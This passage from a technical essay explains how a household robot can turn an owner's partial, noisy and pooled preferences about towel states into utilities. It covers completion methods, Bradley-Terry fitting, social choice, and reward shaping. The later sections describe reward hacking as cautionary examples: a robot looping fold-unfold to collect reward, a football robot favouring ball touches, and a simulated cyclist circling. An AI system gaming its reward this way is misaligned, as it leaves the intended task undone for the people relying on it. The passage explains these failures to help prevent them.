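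Adding G also changes the value of trying the second fold. The mean positions of F, H and N become 2.2, 4.6 and 5.8, so trying the fold is now worth (2.2 + 5.8)/2 = 4. This is less than the 4.6 for H, so the robot should leave the towel alone.

In Armstrong's method, G doesn't break the tie between S and F, because both stay one step above C. But it doubles the gap between F and H from 2 to 4, while the gap between H and N stays at 2. H now has a utility of 2.33 and attempting a second fold is worth only 1.33, so here too the robot should leave the towel alone. A new state between C and F, such as a towel spread on the table but badly wrinkled, would also break the tie. F would then be two steps above C and S only one, so the drawer would rank below F.

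*Categorial preferences and utility functions* raises this objection for judgements that fall into separate groups with no comparisons between them. Armstrong's method centres each group's scores on zero. If an owner ranks four states of a towel, and separately three states of a mug, the towel states get −3, −1, 1 and 3 and the mug states get −2, 0 and 2, so the best towel state outranks the best mug state. Splitting the worst mug state into three that the owner can barely tell apart, but does rank, changes the mug scores to −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, and the best mug state then outranks the best towel state. The post calls such near-duplicates "virtual copies".

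Armstrong replied that each partial preference should represent a single mental model, such as "more people smiling is better", with every comparison in it counting equally. A barely noticeable difference would go in a separate preference with a very low weight, so the three near-identical mugs would hardly affect anything else. His critic answered that this postpones the work until someone combines the preferences, and Armstrong agreed.

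Another reader objected to the centring itself. Someone might hold one preference between worlds where everybody's needs are met and another between worlds of extreme poverty. The method would give both groups the same average utility, which is absurd. Armstrong responded by adding a third preference, that extreme poverty is worse. That works, but the method then gives sensible results across groups only after somebody has asked how the groups compare.

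### Weights and strengths

About six weeks after the first post, Armstrong replaced this version in *Toy model piece #4*. He objected that preorders allow too many kinds of structure, so turning one into a utility takes a complicated minimisation. The new definition restricts a partial preference to separate chains and cycles, in which each state has at most one neighbour directly above it and one directly below. The towel order branches at C, so it has to become two preferences: the chain C, F, H, N and the pair C, S.

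Armstrong originally planned to combine preferences by turning each one into a utility function, multiplying it by a weight and adding the results, but *Toy model piece #5* concedes that this method "fails". The towel example shows why. Suppose the owner's four judgements are preferences of equal weight, and each gives half a point to the better state and takes half a point from the worse. F gains half a point for being better than C and loses half for being worse than H. H gains half for being better than F and loses half for being worse than N. Both end with 0, although the owner directly ranked H above F. Under this method, a state can rise simply because it appears in many favourable comparisons.

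The replacement sets utilities so that the gaps between them are as close as possible, in squared error, to the gaps in the separate preferences multiplied by their weights. Armstrong's example has preferences for A over B, B over C and A over C, all with weight 1. The gaps can't all be 1, because the first two would put A two points above C. The solution with the least squared error puts B midway between A and C, with A 4/3 above C.

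The owner's judgements about the towel don't conflict, but the result depends on how we divide them up. If we treat them as four separate pairs of equal weight, F and S each score one point above C, so they tie as before. If we treat them as one four-state chain and one pair, the method first stretches both to the same height. N and S then each score one point above C, so the drawer ranks as high as the neat fold. S has now tied with F, H and N in turn, although the owner has said nothing more about S.

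Changing the weights can put S almost anywhere. If the pair C, S has half the weight of the chain, S ranks between F and H. The owner would have to supply the weights, because a bare ranking doesn't contain them.

*Categorial preferences and utility functions* proposes collecting the strength of each preference directly. The owner might report that F beats C by 3, H beats F by 1, N beats H by 1, and S beats C by 2. Starting from C at 0 and adding the strengths along each line gives S 2, F 3, H 4 and N 5. The drawer now ranks below the flat towel because of the strengths the owner reported. Adding G doesn't change this, because G only divides the gap of 1 between F and H into two smaller ones.

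Strengths can also be checked for consistency, because the steps around any loop must sum to zero, counting steps up as positive and steps down as negative. If the owner added that S beats F by 1, going from C to F to S would give 4, while going directly from C to S gives 2, so at least one answer must be wrong. The post proves that if every loop sums to zero and the judgements connect all the states, the utility is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. If the judgements leave the states in separate groups, the engineer still has to choose how the groups compare.

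People may not be able to give consistent strengths. The batch effects that led Kingston and Egerstedt to avoid scores would presumably come back. According to the post, which doesn't settle how to find the most reasonable repair, real answers may well fail the loop test. I still expect rough strengths, such as "slightly" and "much", to be worth collecting for the few pairs that affect what the robot does.

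### Keeping the missing comparisons

All of these methods assign S a number that implies comparisons the owner didn't make. Whether that is a fault depends on why the owner didn't make them. Terzopoulou and Endriss, in *Aggregating Incomplete Pairwise Preferences by Weight*, distinguish a full ranking that we know only in part from preferences that are themselves incomplete. If the owner has a full ranking, one of the four linear extensions is correct, and choosing one is a guess that a later answer could confirm. If the owner really can't compare a tidy room with an uncreased towel, all four are wrong, because each contains three comparisons that the owner rejects.

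An engineer can avoid the false comparisons by giving each state several numbers. One state is better than another if it is at least as high on every number and higher on at least one. If each state is higher on a different number, the two are incomparable.

Two numbers are enough for the towel. Take the linear extension that puts S as low as possible (C, S, F, H, N) and the one that puts it as high as possible (C, F, H, N, S), and write down each state's place in both:

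- C: (1, 1)
- S: (2, 5)
- F: (3, 2)
- H: (4, 3)
- N: (5, 4)

N is higher than H on both numbers, so it ranks above H. S is lower than F, H and N on the left-hand number and higher than all of them on the right-hand one, so it remains incomparable to each. These pairs reproduce the owner's seven comparisons and add no others. The numbers come only from the order, so reading them as "how uncreased the towel is" and "how tidy the room is" is a guess, and the owner may have had something else in mind.

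A realizer of a partial order is a set of linear extensions that agree on exactly the pairs in that order. The order dimension is the size of the smallest realizer. The towel order has dimension 2, since a single ranking would have to place S above or below every other state. Drago and colleagues prove that the smallest vector utility matching a partial order exactly has as many numbers as the order dimension.

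They also prove that constructing the shortest such vector is NP-hard, so no fast method works in all cases unless many problems believed to be hard turn out to be easy. The difficulty comes from the order dimension. Even checking whether it is at most 3 is NP-hard, and under a similar assumption, no fast algorithm can guarantee a reasonable approximation of it for large orders.

Drago and colleagues therefore offer a shortcut that may use more numbers than necessary. It is based on the width of the order, which is the size of the largest set of states in which no two are comparable. The towel order has width 2, because S is incomparable to F but no three states are all incomparable to each other. The method divides the states into a number of chains equal to the width, for instance one containing C, F, H and N and another containing only S. For each chain, it builds a linear extension that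 ranks the chain's members above everything incomparable to them. The extension for the long chain places S just above C, and the extension for the other chain places S at the top. These are the two rankings used above.

The computing time grows at most in proportion to n(n + w²) for n states and width w, which is manageable, but the shortcut can produce more utilities than needed. The 100 photographs in three piles have a width of 60, so the shortcut produces 60 numbers for each photograph. Two would be enough. The first comes from a list of the piles from worst to best, with the photographs in any order inside each pile, and the second comes from the same list with the order inside each pile reversed.

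*Coordinate-free utility theory* (2025) goes further and keeps every utility function compatible with the preferences. These functions form a convex cone: adding two of them, or multiplying one by a positive number, gives another compatible function. With C fixed at 0, a function in the towel's cone is determined by the utility gaps along the four lines of the Hasse diagram, each of which can grow or shrink independently. Answers about how strong the preferences are narrow the cone, and if they narrowed it to a single ray, only the unit of utility would remain undetermined.

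If some pairs of states are left unranked, the robot may be unable to choose between them when it has to act. N, at (5, 4), and S, at (2, 5), are each better than the other on one number, and no other state ranks above either, so the robot has no reason to prefer one. Adding the two numbers would settle the choice, with 9 for N and 7 for S, but it would also tie S with H again and bring back the comparisons that the vector was meant to avoid. The robot can ask the owner about N and S, or follow a rule for choosing between plans when neither dominates the other.

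## Fitting a utility function to noisy comparisons

Completing a partial order works when every judgement is correct. But people press the wrong button, change their minds and misread photographs. Suppose an engineer shows the owner pairs of photographs, and the owner picks H (folded in half) over F (flat on the table) in 8 of 10 answers, and N (folded neatly) over H in 9 of 10. No ranking agrees with all 20 answers. The engineer therefore looks for a utility function U(s) that agrees with them as well as possible and also scores states the owner has never compared.

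### The ranking support vector machine

A support vector machine separates two classes of examples while leaving as wide a margin between them as it can. Joachims, in *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data*, adapted it in 2002 to rank web pages. Each item has a list of features Φ(s), and its utility is a weighted sum of them, U(s) = w · Φ(s). Every answer that a is better than b adds a constraint:

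U(a) ≥ U(b) + 1 − ξ, with ξ ≥ 0

The 1 is the margin by which the better item should win. The slack ξ is the amount by which an answer misses that margin. It is 0 if the margin is met, between 0 and 1 if the order is right but the two utilities are too close, and more than 1 if the order is wrong. The program then chooses the weights that minimise

½‖w‖² + λ Σ ξ,

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and the engineer sets λ. A large λ makes the program fit the answers closely, and a small one keeps the weights small.

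Joachims shows that minimising the number of answers the ranking gets wrong is NP-hard. Minimising the total slack instead limits the mistakes, because the total slack is never less than the number of wrong answers, and it leaves no local optima in which a search could get stuck. This amounts to training an ordinary support vector machine to classify the differences Φ(a) − Φ(b).

The method needs constraints only for pairs that somebody judged. Joachims took these constraints from clicks. If a user reads down a page of results and clicks on links 1, 3 and 7, the user probably preferred link 3 to link 2, and link 7 to links 2, 4, 5 and 6. Those five judgements form a partial order. Joachims reports that his system outperformed Google for one group of users after a couple of hundred training examples.

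For the towel, the engineer can give each state its own weight, which is then its utility. With λ = 1, the 20 answers produce utilities of −1 for F, 0 for H and 1 for N. Both gaps are 1, although the owner was more consistent about N and H than about H and F. This is because widening a gap up to 1 reduces the slack on the majority of the answers, while widening it further only adds slack on the minority. The fitted utilities therefore reflect which state usually won, but not how often.

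### The Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model does use the frequencies. It makes the probability of an answer a logistic function of the utility difference:

P(a chosen over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(U(a) − U(b))))

Under the Bradley–Terry model, two states with equal utilities each win half of their comparisons with each other. A state whose utility is 1 higher wins 73% of the time, and one whose utility is 3 higher wins 95%. Ernst Zermelo introduced the model in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Hunter (2004) points out in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* that ordinary logistic regression can fit it.

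To fit the model, the engineer chooses the utilities that make the recorded answers most probable, treating the answers as independent. Under the formula, the odds of choosing a over b are exp(U(a) − U(b)), so the gap between two utilities is the logarithm of the odds. H beat F by 8 to 2, which gives a gap of ln 4, or 1.39, and N beat H by 9 to 1, which gives ln 9, or 2.20. If F has a utility of 0, H has 1.39 and N has 3.58. Adding the same number to all three would not change the fit, because the odds depend only on differences in utility.

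The owner never compared N with F, but the model still predicts the choice. The utilities of N and F differ by ln 4 + ln 9 = ln 36, so the predicted odds that the owner will choose N are 36 to 1.

This prediction can be wrong. Suppose the engineer asks about N and F, and N wins only 8 of 10. Then no three utilities reproduce all three frequencies. The best-fitting utilities give H a 70% chance against F, N an 80% chance against H and N a 90% chance against F, whereas the owner chose them 80%, 90% and 80% of the time. The utility gap between F and H shrinks from 1.39 to 0.84, although the owner gave no new answers about that pair. With only ten answers per pair, errors this large could be due to chance. If they persisted over hundreds of answers, the owner's choices would not fit on a single utility scale.

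With more than a few states, a computer has to find the utilities by repeated adjustment. Newman's *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* gives a small change to Zermelo's original procedure that reaches the same answer, in some cases over a hundred times faster.

### Rankings of three or more states

An owner who puts several photographs in order provides more than a pair at a time. The Plackett–Luce model treats such a ranking as a series of choices: the owner picks the best photograph, then the best of those that remain, and so on. At each stage, the probability of picking a state is exp(U) for that state divided by the sum of exp(U) over the states still available. The fitted utilities make exp(U) equal to 1 for F, 4 for H and 36 for N, so the probability of the ranking N, H, F is

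36/(36 + 4 + 1) × 4/(4 + 1) = 0.70.

Hunter shows that the model is consistent across sets of different sizes. N has a 90% chance of ranking above H whether the owner sees two photographs or twenty, so the engineer can combine short and long rankings in one fit.

He applied the model to the 2002 NASCAR season, in which 87 drivers took part in some of the 36 races. Among the drivers he lists, P. Jones has the highest score, 4.15, after entering one race and finishing fourth. M. Martin entered all 36, with an average place of about 12, and scored 2.08. The standard errors, 1.57 for Jones and 1.05 for Martin, show that Jones's score is less certain, but a program that reads only the scores would miss this. A robot could likewise pursue a state that ranked highest because of one lucky comparison, the only time the owner saw it.

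### Scoring states nobody compared

Features let the fitted utility function score states that were never compared, because states with the same feature share its weight. Suppose the only feature is the number of completed folds, which is 0 for F, 1 for H and 2 for N. A towel folded in thirds also has two folds, so it gets the same score as N without being compared. That is wrong if the owner likes it no more than H. The stuffed towel S and the crumpled towel C have no folds, so both tie with F. The shared weight also makes the gap between F and H equal to the gap between H and N. The Bradley–Terry model sets both to ln(17/3), or 1.73, from the combined 17 wins and 3 losses.

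More features would separate these states, but a weighted sum still can't express every preference. An extra fold may improve a hand towel and spoil a tablecloth. A neural network can represent such combinations. It replaces w · Φ(s) with a function U_θ(s), whose many internal weights θ the program adjusts to reduce

−ln P(a chosen over b),

added up over all the answers. The comparisons and the logistic formula stay the same. Joachims's method can learn curved functions too, using kernels, which measure similarity between items.

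Manning's textbook chapter *Utility landscape* uses folding clothes as its example. An existing image network, VGG16, turns each picture into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to rank the pictures. Because the utility depends only on the state, the robot doesn't have to copy the person's movements or work out which of its joints corresponds to a human elbow. Shukla and colleagues' robot watched people fold t-shirts, then proposed plans for garments it had never seen, which requires a utility that carries over to new states.

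A large network can also reproduce every answer it was trained on, including the mistakes, so matching those answers is little evidence that it learned the right ranking. The engineer has to test it on comparisons that weren't used in training.

### Fitting a partial order directly

LEOPARD, the method by Brown and colleagues that learns from preferences and demonstrations together, extends the Plackett–Luce idea to partial orders. For each item, it imagines a choice between that item and everything the order places below it:

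P(x chosen) = exp(β U(x)) / (exp(β U(x)) + Σ exp(β U(y))), summed over every y below x

The coefficient β measures the source's reliability. At β = 0 the choices are random, and at large β the source nearly always picks the better item. The program multiplies these probabilities for all the items. In the towel order, the owner picks N from N, H, F and C, then H from H, F and C, then F from F and C, and separately S from S and C. The owner never chooses between S and any of F, H or N, so the program needs no made-up comparisons for those pairs. It still gives S a utility, and therefore a place in the ranking.

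The loss is the negative logarithm of the product. Brown and colleagues prove that if the loss is below ln 2, or about 0.69, the utilities rank every pair in the order correctly. The loss can only be this low when the answers don't contradict each other. The ten answers about H and F contribute at least 5.0 to the loss, because two of them favour F.

Using a separate choice for each item helps keep every demonstrated state above the robot's own results. Suppose the engineer demonstrates two good results, H and N, and asks only that at least one of them beat the robot's own results. A high score for N satisfies that, and the fit could leave H below F, the state the robot already produces. Brown and colleagues show that two natural-looking alternatives to their formula can fail in this way. A robot that learns by small steps might then never get past F to discover N.

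LEOPARD was tested on four simulated tasks: making a two-legged runner (Half Cheetah) and a four-legged one (Ant) move forward, crossing a grid beside a cliff, and landing a spacecraft. Each method ran 16 times per task from different random starts. All the methods learned from a mixture of comparisons and good demonstrations. The table shows the average true reward, with standard errors, for LEOPARD and for the best result from two existing methods.

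| Task | LEOPARD | Best existing method |
|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 5,650 ± 386 | 1,540 ± 374 |
| Cliff Walking | 670 ± 116 | 1 ± 163 |
| Lunar Lander | −140 ± 50 | −684 ± 32 |
| Ant | 2,630 ± 322 | 150 ± 131 |

The differences are large, but the tests favoured LEOPARD in two respects. Brown and colleagues set the amount of feedback by finding how much LEOPARD needed to do moderately well. They also generated the comparisons by computer, using the logistic formula that LEOPARD assumes, which people's answers may not follow. For Cliff Walking, they excluded runs with extreme losses, including two of LEOPARD's 16.

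LEOPARD's advantage was smaller with good demonstrations alone. DeepIRL, an existing method, scored 849 on Cliff Walking against LEOPARD's 580, though the standard errors are too large to say which was better. On all four tasks, LEOPARD had a lower average with comparisons alone than with demonstrations alone. On Ant, it scored 1,510 with comparisons and 3,000 with demonstrations. LEOPARD also ranked stretches of behaviour rather than finished states. The formula applies to both, but the results don't show how well it would rank the finished states of towels.

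### When the fitted utility has no limit

Suppose the owner prefers F to C in 9 of 10 answers and S to C in 10 of 10, and never compares S with anything else. F is then ln 9 above C. The probability that S wins all ten comparisons is 28% if S is 2 above C, 94% if it is 5 above and 99.95% if it is 10 above. A larger gap always fits better, so there is no best one. The program keeps raising S until it reaches its limit on the number of steps. By then S may be far above N, and the robot would stuff every towel in the drawer even though the owner never compared the two.

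One different answer would have prevented this. If the owner had picked C over S once, perhaps by pressing the wrong button, the gap would be ln 9 and S would tie with F.

Lester Ford gave the condition for a finite and unique fit in 1957. If we draw an arrow from every winner to every state it has beaten, we must be able to follow the arrows from any state to any other. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) calls this strong connection. The condition fails for the towel because no arrow leads to S.

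The condition can fail in two ways. If nobody compares a towel state with a mug state, the two groups have no common scale. If one group wins every comparison with the other, fitting widens the gap between them without limit. Hunter had to remove four drivers from his NASCAR data before fitting because they finished last in every race they entered.

If an owner never contradicts herself, the Bradley–Terry model has no finite fit for any of her preferences, because it estimates the gaps in utility between states from how often her comparisons conflict.

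If the form has an "equal" button, ties can help ensure a unique fit. For two models that allow ties, Hunter shows that strong connection plus at least one tie is sufficient. Data can fail such a condition and still have a unique fit. *Evaluability of paired comparison data in stochastic paired comparison models* (2025) proves the necessary and sufficient condition for a wide class of models with three possible answers.

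The usual remedy is regularisation, which penalises extreme utilities. Newman recommends an easily interpreted version that adds two invented comparisons for every state, one win and one loss, against an imaginary average state with a utility of 0. Every state then has a path of arrows to every other, so the fit is always finite. The engineer can weaken the penalty by counting each invented comparison as a fraction of a real one.

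The table shows what happens to S in three fits to the same 40 answers, ten for each of the four pairs.

| State | Support vector machine, λ = 1 | Bradley–Terry, one invented win and loss | Bradley–Terry, a hundredth of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, crumpled on the floor | −1.5 | −2.48 | −3.75 |
| F, flat on the table | −0.5 | −0.72 | −1.55 |
| H, folded in half | 0.5 | 0.21 | −0.17 |
| N, folded neatly | 1.5 | 1.79 | 2.02 |
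| S, stuffed in the drawer | 0 | 0.78 | 3.24 |

S ranks between F and H in the first fit, between H and N in the second, and above everything in the third. In the support vector machine, any utility for S at least 1 above C's satisfies the answers about S, so the penalty on large weights pulls S's utility to exactly 0. In the other two fits, S rises until the invented loss outweighs the ten real wins. The order of C, F, H and N is the same in all three fits because the owner's answers determine it. By choosing the penalty, the engineer has also chosen where S ranks, probably without meaning to.

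LEOPARD similarly penalises abrupt changes in reward from one step to the next, because smooth rewards are easier for a robot to learn from. Where the answers don't determine how much the scores of consecutive states should differ, the penalty favours similar scores, whatever the owner thinks of those states.

The remedy that uses the owner's views is to ask the owner to compare S with H, or S with N. A program can easily check for strong connection before fitting, and a state that breaks it is a good one to ask about next.

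### What the gaps measure

If fitted gaps are used as a cardinal utility for gambles, the robot's decision can depend on very few answers. In the earlier choice between keeping H and trying for N at the risk of F, the Bradley–Terry fit gives the attempt an expected utility of (0 + 3.58)/2 = 1.79, compared with 1.39 for H, so the robot should try. If one answer in each set of ten changed, so that H beat F in 9 comparisons instead of 8 and N beat H in 8 instead of 9, the utility of H would rise to 2.20 and the robot should keep H.

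The gaps between fitted utilities reflect how consistently the owner chose, which may have little to do with how much the owner cared. An owner might always pick a neat towel over an equally neat one with its label sticking out, but hardly mind getting the wrong one. The same owner might choose a tidy room over an uncreased towel only half the time, even though the choice matters a great deal to them. Consistency measures strength of preference only if people hesitate more over small differences than large ones, and if this relationship is the same for every pair.

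Comparisons alone can't test that assumption. In LEOPARD's formula, β multiplies every utility, so doubling all the utilities and halving β gives the same probabilities. If β varies from pair to pair because some photographs are clearer than others, the fit will assign larger utility gaps to the clearer pairs.

If the owner is asked the same question repeatedly, she may remember her earlier answer and repeat it. Ten answers then give little more information than one, and the fitted utility gap comes out too large. Lambert notes in *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter on training language models from human feedback, that people's preferences can also shift as they label many examples in a row, while the models fitted to their answers treat those answers as independent.

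The fitted order of the states is more reliable than the fitted gaps in utility between them. If the robot's decision depends on the size of a gap, the engineer should ask the owner about the gamble directly, for example whether the robot should leave a towel folded in half or risk that fold to try for a neat one.

### Pooling several people

If ten people each answer once and eight choose H, the gap of ln 4 describes how the group is split. It doesn't measure how strongly people feel, since the eight might only slightly prefer H while the other two strongly dislike it. Combining different people's preferences also raises problems that remain even when nobody makes a mistake.

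Suppose a household has three members with these rankings, from best to worst:

- N, H, S
- H, S, N
- S, N, H

This is Condorcet's paradox again, because N beats H, H beats S and S beats N, each by two votes to one. Whichever state the robot brings about, two members would have preferred the same alternative. The Bradley–Terry model gives N, H and S equal utilities here, so a robot using it would treat them as interchangeable, although every member strictly prefers one state in each pair.

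*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2004) asks whether such cycles are merely a quirk of majority voting, and points to Arrow's theorem for the answer that they are not. Kenneth Arrow considered rules that take any set of individual rankings and produce one collective ranking. He proved in 1951 that, with at least three options and two or more people, no such rule meets three modest requirements:

- If everyone prefers a to b, the collective ranking puts a above b.
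- The collective order of a and b depends only on how each person orders a and b, and not on where anyone puts other options.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences always become the collective ones.

Majority voting on each pair meets all three, but it does not always produce a ranking, as the household shows.

Pini, Rossi and colleagues (2009) show in *Aggregating Partially Ordered Preferences* that impossibility results like Arrow's still hold when both the individual and the collective orders may be incomplete. A rule therefore can't avoid these results just by calling two states incomparable whenever people disagree. The requirement about dictators has to change, because a collective order that can leave pairs unranked can give someone a veto instead of full control. The revised version requires that the collective order contradict each person in at least some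 cases.

The Pareto rule, for example, ranks a above b only if everyone does (Pini, Rossi and colleagues, *Computing possible and necessary winners from incomplete partially-ordered preferences*). Every member therefore has a veto, and the resulting ranking never contradicts anyone's preferences. For this household, the rule leaves N, H and S all incomparable. This accurately reflects what the members agree on, but it doesn't determine where the robot should put the towel.

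An engineer who wants a complete ranking has to give up one of Arrow's requirements, usually the second. Kemeny's rule picks the ranking with the fewest disagreements, where each pair of states that a member orders the other way counts as one disagreement. Joachims uses the same count to measure how far a search engine's results are from the ideal order. The Borda count gives a state one point for every state that a member ranks below it, and adds up the points from all the members. Both rules produce a tie for the household of three, because the members' own rankings have four disagreements each under Kemeny's rule, and every state gets three Borda points.

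The two rules can also disagree. Suppose three members of a household of five rank the states N, H, S and the other two rank them H, S, N. Kemeny's rule chooses N, H, S, with four disagreements. The Borda count gives 6 points to N, 7 to H and 2 to S, so H wins. If the household stopped using the drawer and removed S from the list, N would beat H by 3 points to 2. The Borda order of N and H therefore depends on whether S is on the list, which violates Arrow's second requirement.

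A fitted utility can end up ranking states by Borda count without anyone choosing that rule. At the best Bradley–Terry fit, each state's expected number of wins equals its actual number. If every pair is compared equally often, a state with more wins therefore gets a higher utility, and its number of wins is its Borda score. In the household of five, with each member comparing each pair once, the model gives N a 42% chance of beating H, although 60% of the members chose N. The software doesn't report a problem, and if the engineer didn't record who gave each answer, the members' disagreements look like one person's mistakes.

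How often each pair is compared also affects the result. An engineer who asks about H and S more often gives H extra wins, which can change how H compares with N even though no member has changed their mind. This can happen by accident when the engineer chooses questions for how informative they are.

Recording who answered lets the engineer fit a separate utility for each person, but each fit then has less data, and one person may want different things at different times. In *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) give the example of a usually timid driver who is in a hurry. Their method assumes several hidden utility functions, each producing an unknown share of the answers, and estimates the functions and shares together. In one test task, a robot arm had to put a banana on a shelf. The fruit shelf was full, another held cooked meals, and the one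 with the most room was for toys.

Comparisons of pairs can't always separate the hidden groups. Suppose half of a large household ranks N, H, S and the other half ranks S, H, N. Anonymous answers would split evenly on every pair, as if everyone had guessed. Full rankings would distinguish the two groups from guessing, because H would always be in the middle. Myers and colleagues give a general guarantee for Plackett–Luce models. Enough rankings of K items each will identify up to ⌊(K − 2)/2⌋! groups, where the brackets mean rounding down. The guarantee covers two groups only if people rank at least six items at a time, although fewer may be enough in practice.

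The engineer still has to decide how to combine the members' utilities. Arrow's theorem uses only rankings, and Lambert notes that one response to such results is to assume that utilities can be compared between people. The engineer could then add them up. But the fitted gap between two states grows as a person's answers become more consistent, so a member who answers carefully would count for more than one who rushes. Suppose one member picks N over H in 99 of 100 answers, and two others each pick H over N in 80 of 100. The gaps total ln 99 = 4.60 in favour of N and 2 × ln 4 = 2.77 in favour of H, so the sum favours N even though two of the three members prefer H. Rescaling everyone's utilities to the same range would prevent this, but it assumes that all three care equally about where the towel ends up.

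## How a utility of states differs from a reward for actions

Whether an engineer completes a partial order or fits noisy answers, the result is a utility U(s) for every state. Most planning and learning software instead requires a reward at each step. The engineer could use U(s) as that reward, but then even a robot with a correct ranking might repeatedly fold and unfold the same towel.

A utility of states differs from a reward for actions in three ways, and treating them as one difference causes confusion. One difference is that a function can score a state, as R(s) does, or an action taken in a state, as R(s, a) does.

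A utility of finished states also counts only once, because an owner who comes home after the robot has finished sees only where the towel ended up. A return adds up the rewards along the whole trajectory, including those for states the owner never saw.

Finally, an owner's utility and a designer's reward both come from people and exist before the robot plans anything. A computer then works out a value function from the rewards, the robot's abilities and its policy.

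| Quantity | What it scores | Changes with the robot's policy? | Changes with the robot's abilities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| U(s) | a state, once | no | no |
| R(s) | a state, at every step | no | no |
| R(s, a) | an action in a state, at every step | no | no, but it applies only to robots with that action |
| Value under a given policy | everything expected after a state | yes | yes |
| Value under the best policy | everything expected after a state | no | yes |

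### Is value tied to actions?

Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, a reward and a discount factor. Zhu and colleagues object that "value" in these models is "tightly dependent on the agent's actions".

A state's value under a value function depends on the robot, because every value assumes a particular policy. Using the best policy removes the dependence on how the robot currently acts, but not on what it can do. With the designer's earlier reward of −1 per action, 10 for a neat fold and 7 for the drawer, a flat towel has a value of 8 for a robot that can fold and 6 for one that can't.

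The objection doesn't apply to a reward of the form R(s), which depends only on the state. A Markov decision process can therefore represent people's preferences over states in its reward. Utility differs from value in that the owner supplies the utility, while a computer calculates the value. Utility doesn't always depend on states alone, either. Zhu and colleagues define it as a number for every possible action or state, and in their study of how people choose a seat, they counted the effort of walking to it.

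The complaint would be fairer if it were about how designers choose rewards in practice. They often add rewards to get a robot moving, such as a point for each step toward a goal, and these points don't reflect anyone's preferences. A designer could use U(s) as the reward instead, but would still have to work out how.

### Paying for every state along the way

Let U be the utility of a towel's state, with values 0 for C (crumpled on the floor), 1 for F (flat on the table), 2 for H (folded in half) and 3 for N (folded neatly). The robot starts at C, receives the utility of each state when it arrives, and can stop at any time. Going to F, H and N and then stopping earns 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, but going to F, H, F, H and F earns 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 7 and leaves the towel flat. Every further fold and unfold adds another 3, so a robot maximizing its total would never finish folding the towel if it had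 enough time.

The ranking is correct and the reward depends only on states, but the robot receives the utility of a half-folded towel as a reward again each time it makes one.

The result also depends on when the job ends. If the robot had to continue for all five steps and kept receiving 3 for a neat towel, going to N and leaving the towel there would earn 1 + 2 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 12, compared with 7 for loitering. A designer who tests the reward on jobs of fixed length could miss the problem, then run into it when the robot is allowed to end a job early.

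Fixed lengths don't fully remove the problem, because some improvements require passing through a state with lower utility first. Suppose the robot finds a towel badly folded in half and has three steps left. Unfolding it and starting again passes through F, H and N and earns 6. Leaving it alone also earns 6 (2 + 2 + 2). If the fitted utility of F were 0.5 instead of 1, the ranking would be unchanged, but starting again would earn only 5.5, so the robot would leave the bad fold.

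Designers have seen the same failure in other tasks. In an example from Brown University's course slides (2024), the designer of a robot footballer adds a reward for getting the ball, and the points for touching it can outweigh those for scoring goals.

### Paying for improvement

The engineer can instead reward the robot for the change in utility, U(s′) − U(s), where s′ is the next state. Going from C to F, H and N then gives a total of 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, while going from C to F, H, F, H and F gives 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The totals are now in the same order as the final states, because unfolding the towel subtracts exactly what folding it added. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* calls rewarding the state itself direct reward shaping and rewarding improvement potential-based reward shaping. "Shaping" means adding rewards to guide a robot, and the "potential" is the function of states whose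 change is used as the reward.

If the designer discounts later rewards by γ, the payment needs a small change, to γU(s′) − U(s). Over three steps the discounted total is

(γU(s₁) − U(s₀)) + γ(γU(s₂) − U(s₁)) + γ²(γU(s₃) − U(s₂)) = γ³U(s₃) − U(s₀).

Every intermediate utility appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. For T steps the total is

γ^T U(s_T) − U(s₀),

which depends only on the first state, the last state and the number of steps.

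The γ in the reward stops the robot from gaining by repeatedly folding and unfolding a towel. With γ = 0.9 and the plain difference U(s′) − U(s), folding a flat towel adds 1 and unfolding it on the next step subtracts only 0.9 after discounting, so each round trip gains 0.1. With γU(s′) − U(s), the round trip totals 0.8 − 0.99 = −0.19, the same as leaving the towel flat for two steps. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) makes a related correction to a common description of the method: single steps around a loop can still earn positive rewards, but the cancellation guarantees that looping never raises the total.

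Discounting can change the ranking of final states, because γ^T shrinks as the job gets longer. With γ = 0.9, reaching N in three steps is worth 2.19 and reaching H in two is worth 1.62, so the robot continues to N. If N took six steps, it would be worth only 1.59, and the robot would do better to stop at H. The owner's ranking doesn't include this trade-off between time and tidiness, though the designer may want it.

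The zero point of the utility also starts to matter. Subtracting 10 from every utility changes neither the ranking nor the gaps. But N is now −7, and reaching it in three steps gives a total of 0.729 × (−7) + 10 = 4.90. Delaying for 20 steps and ending at F gives a higher total, 0.12 × (−9) + 10, or about 8.91. Delay brings a negative final utility closer to zero, so the robot stalls. Armstrong's completed utilities in the earlier example must add up to zero, which makes C, F and S negative. An engineer who discounted them would therefore get this behaviour from any robot that couldn't fold a towel in half.

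For a task that ends, the simplest way to preserve the owner's preference ranking is to use no discounting or to make all plans equally long.

### The policy-invariance theorem

So far the change in utility has been the robot's only reward. To help the robot learn faster, researchers more often add it to a reward that already defines the task. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows when this addition leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

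The teaching slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) illustrate the danger with a program that steers a bicycle toward a goal. Each move loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every move in the right direction. A move forward now gains 2 points and a move back loses 1, so going back and forth gains 1 point each time, and enough repetitions are worth more than the goal. This happened to Randløv and Alstrøm in 1998, when they rewarded their simulated cyclist for riding toward the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

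Ng and colleagues' remedy is to give each state s a potential Φ(s) and add

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

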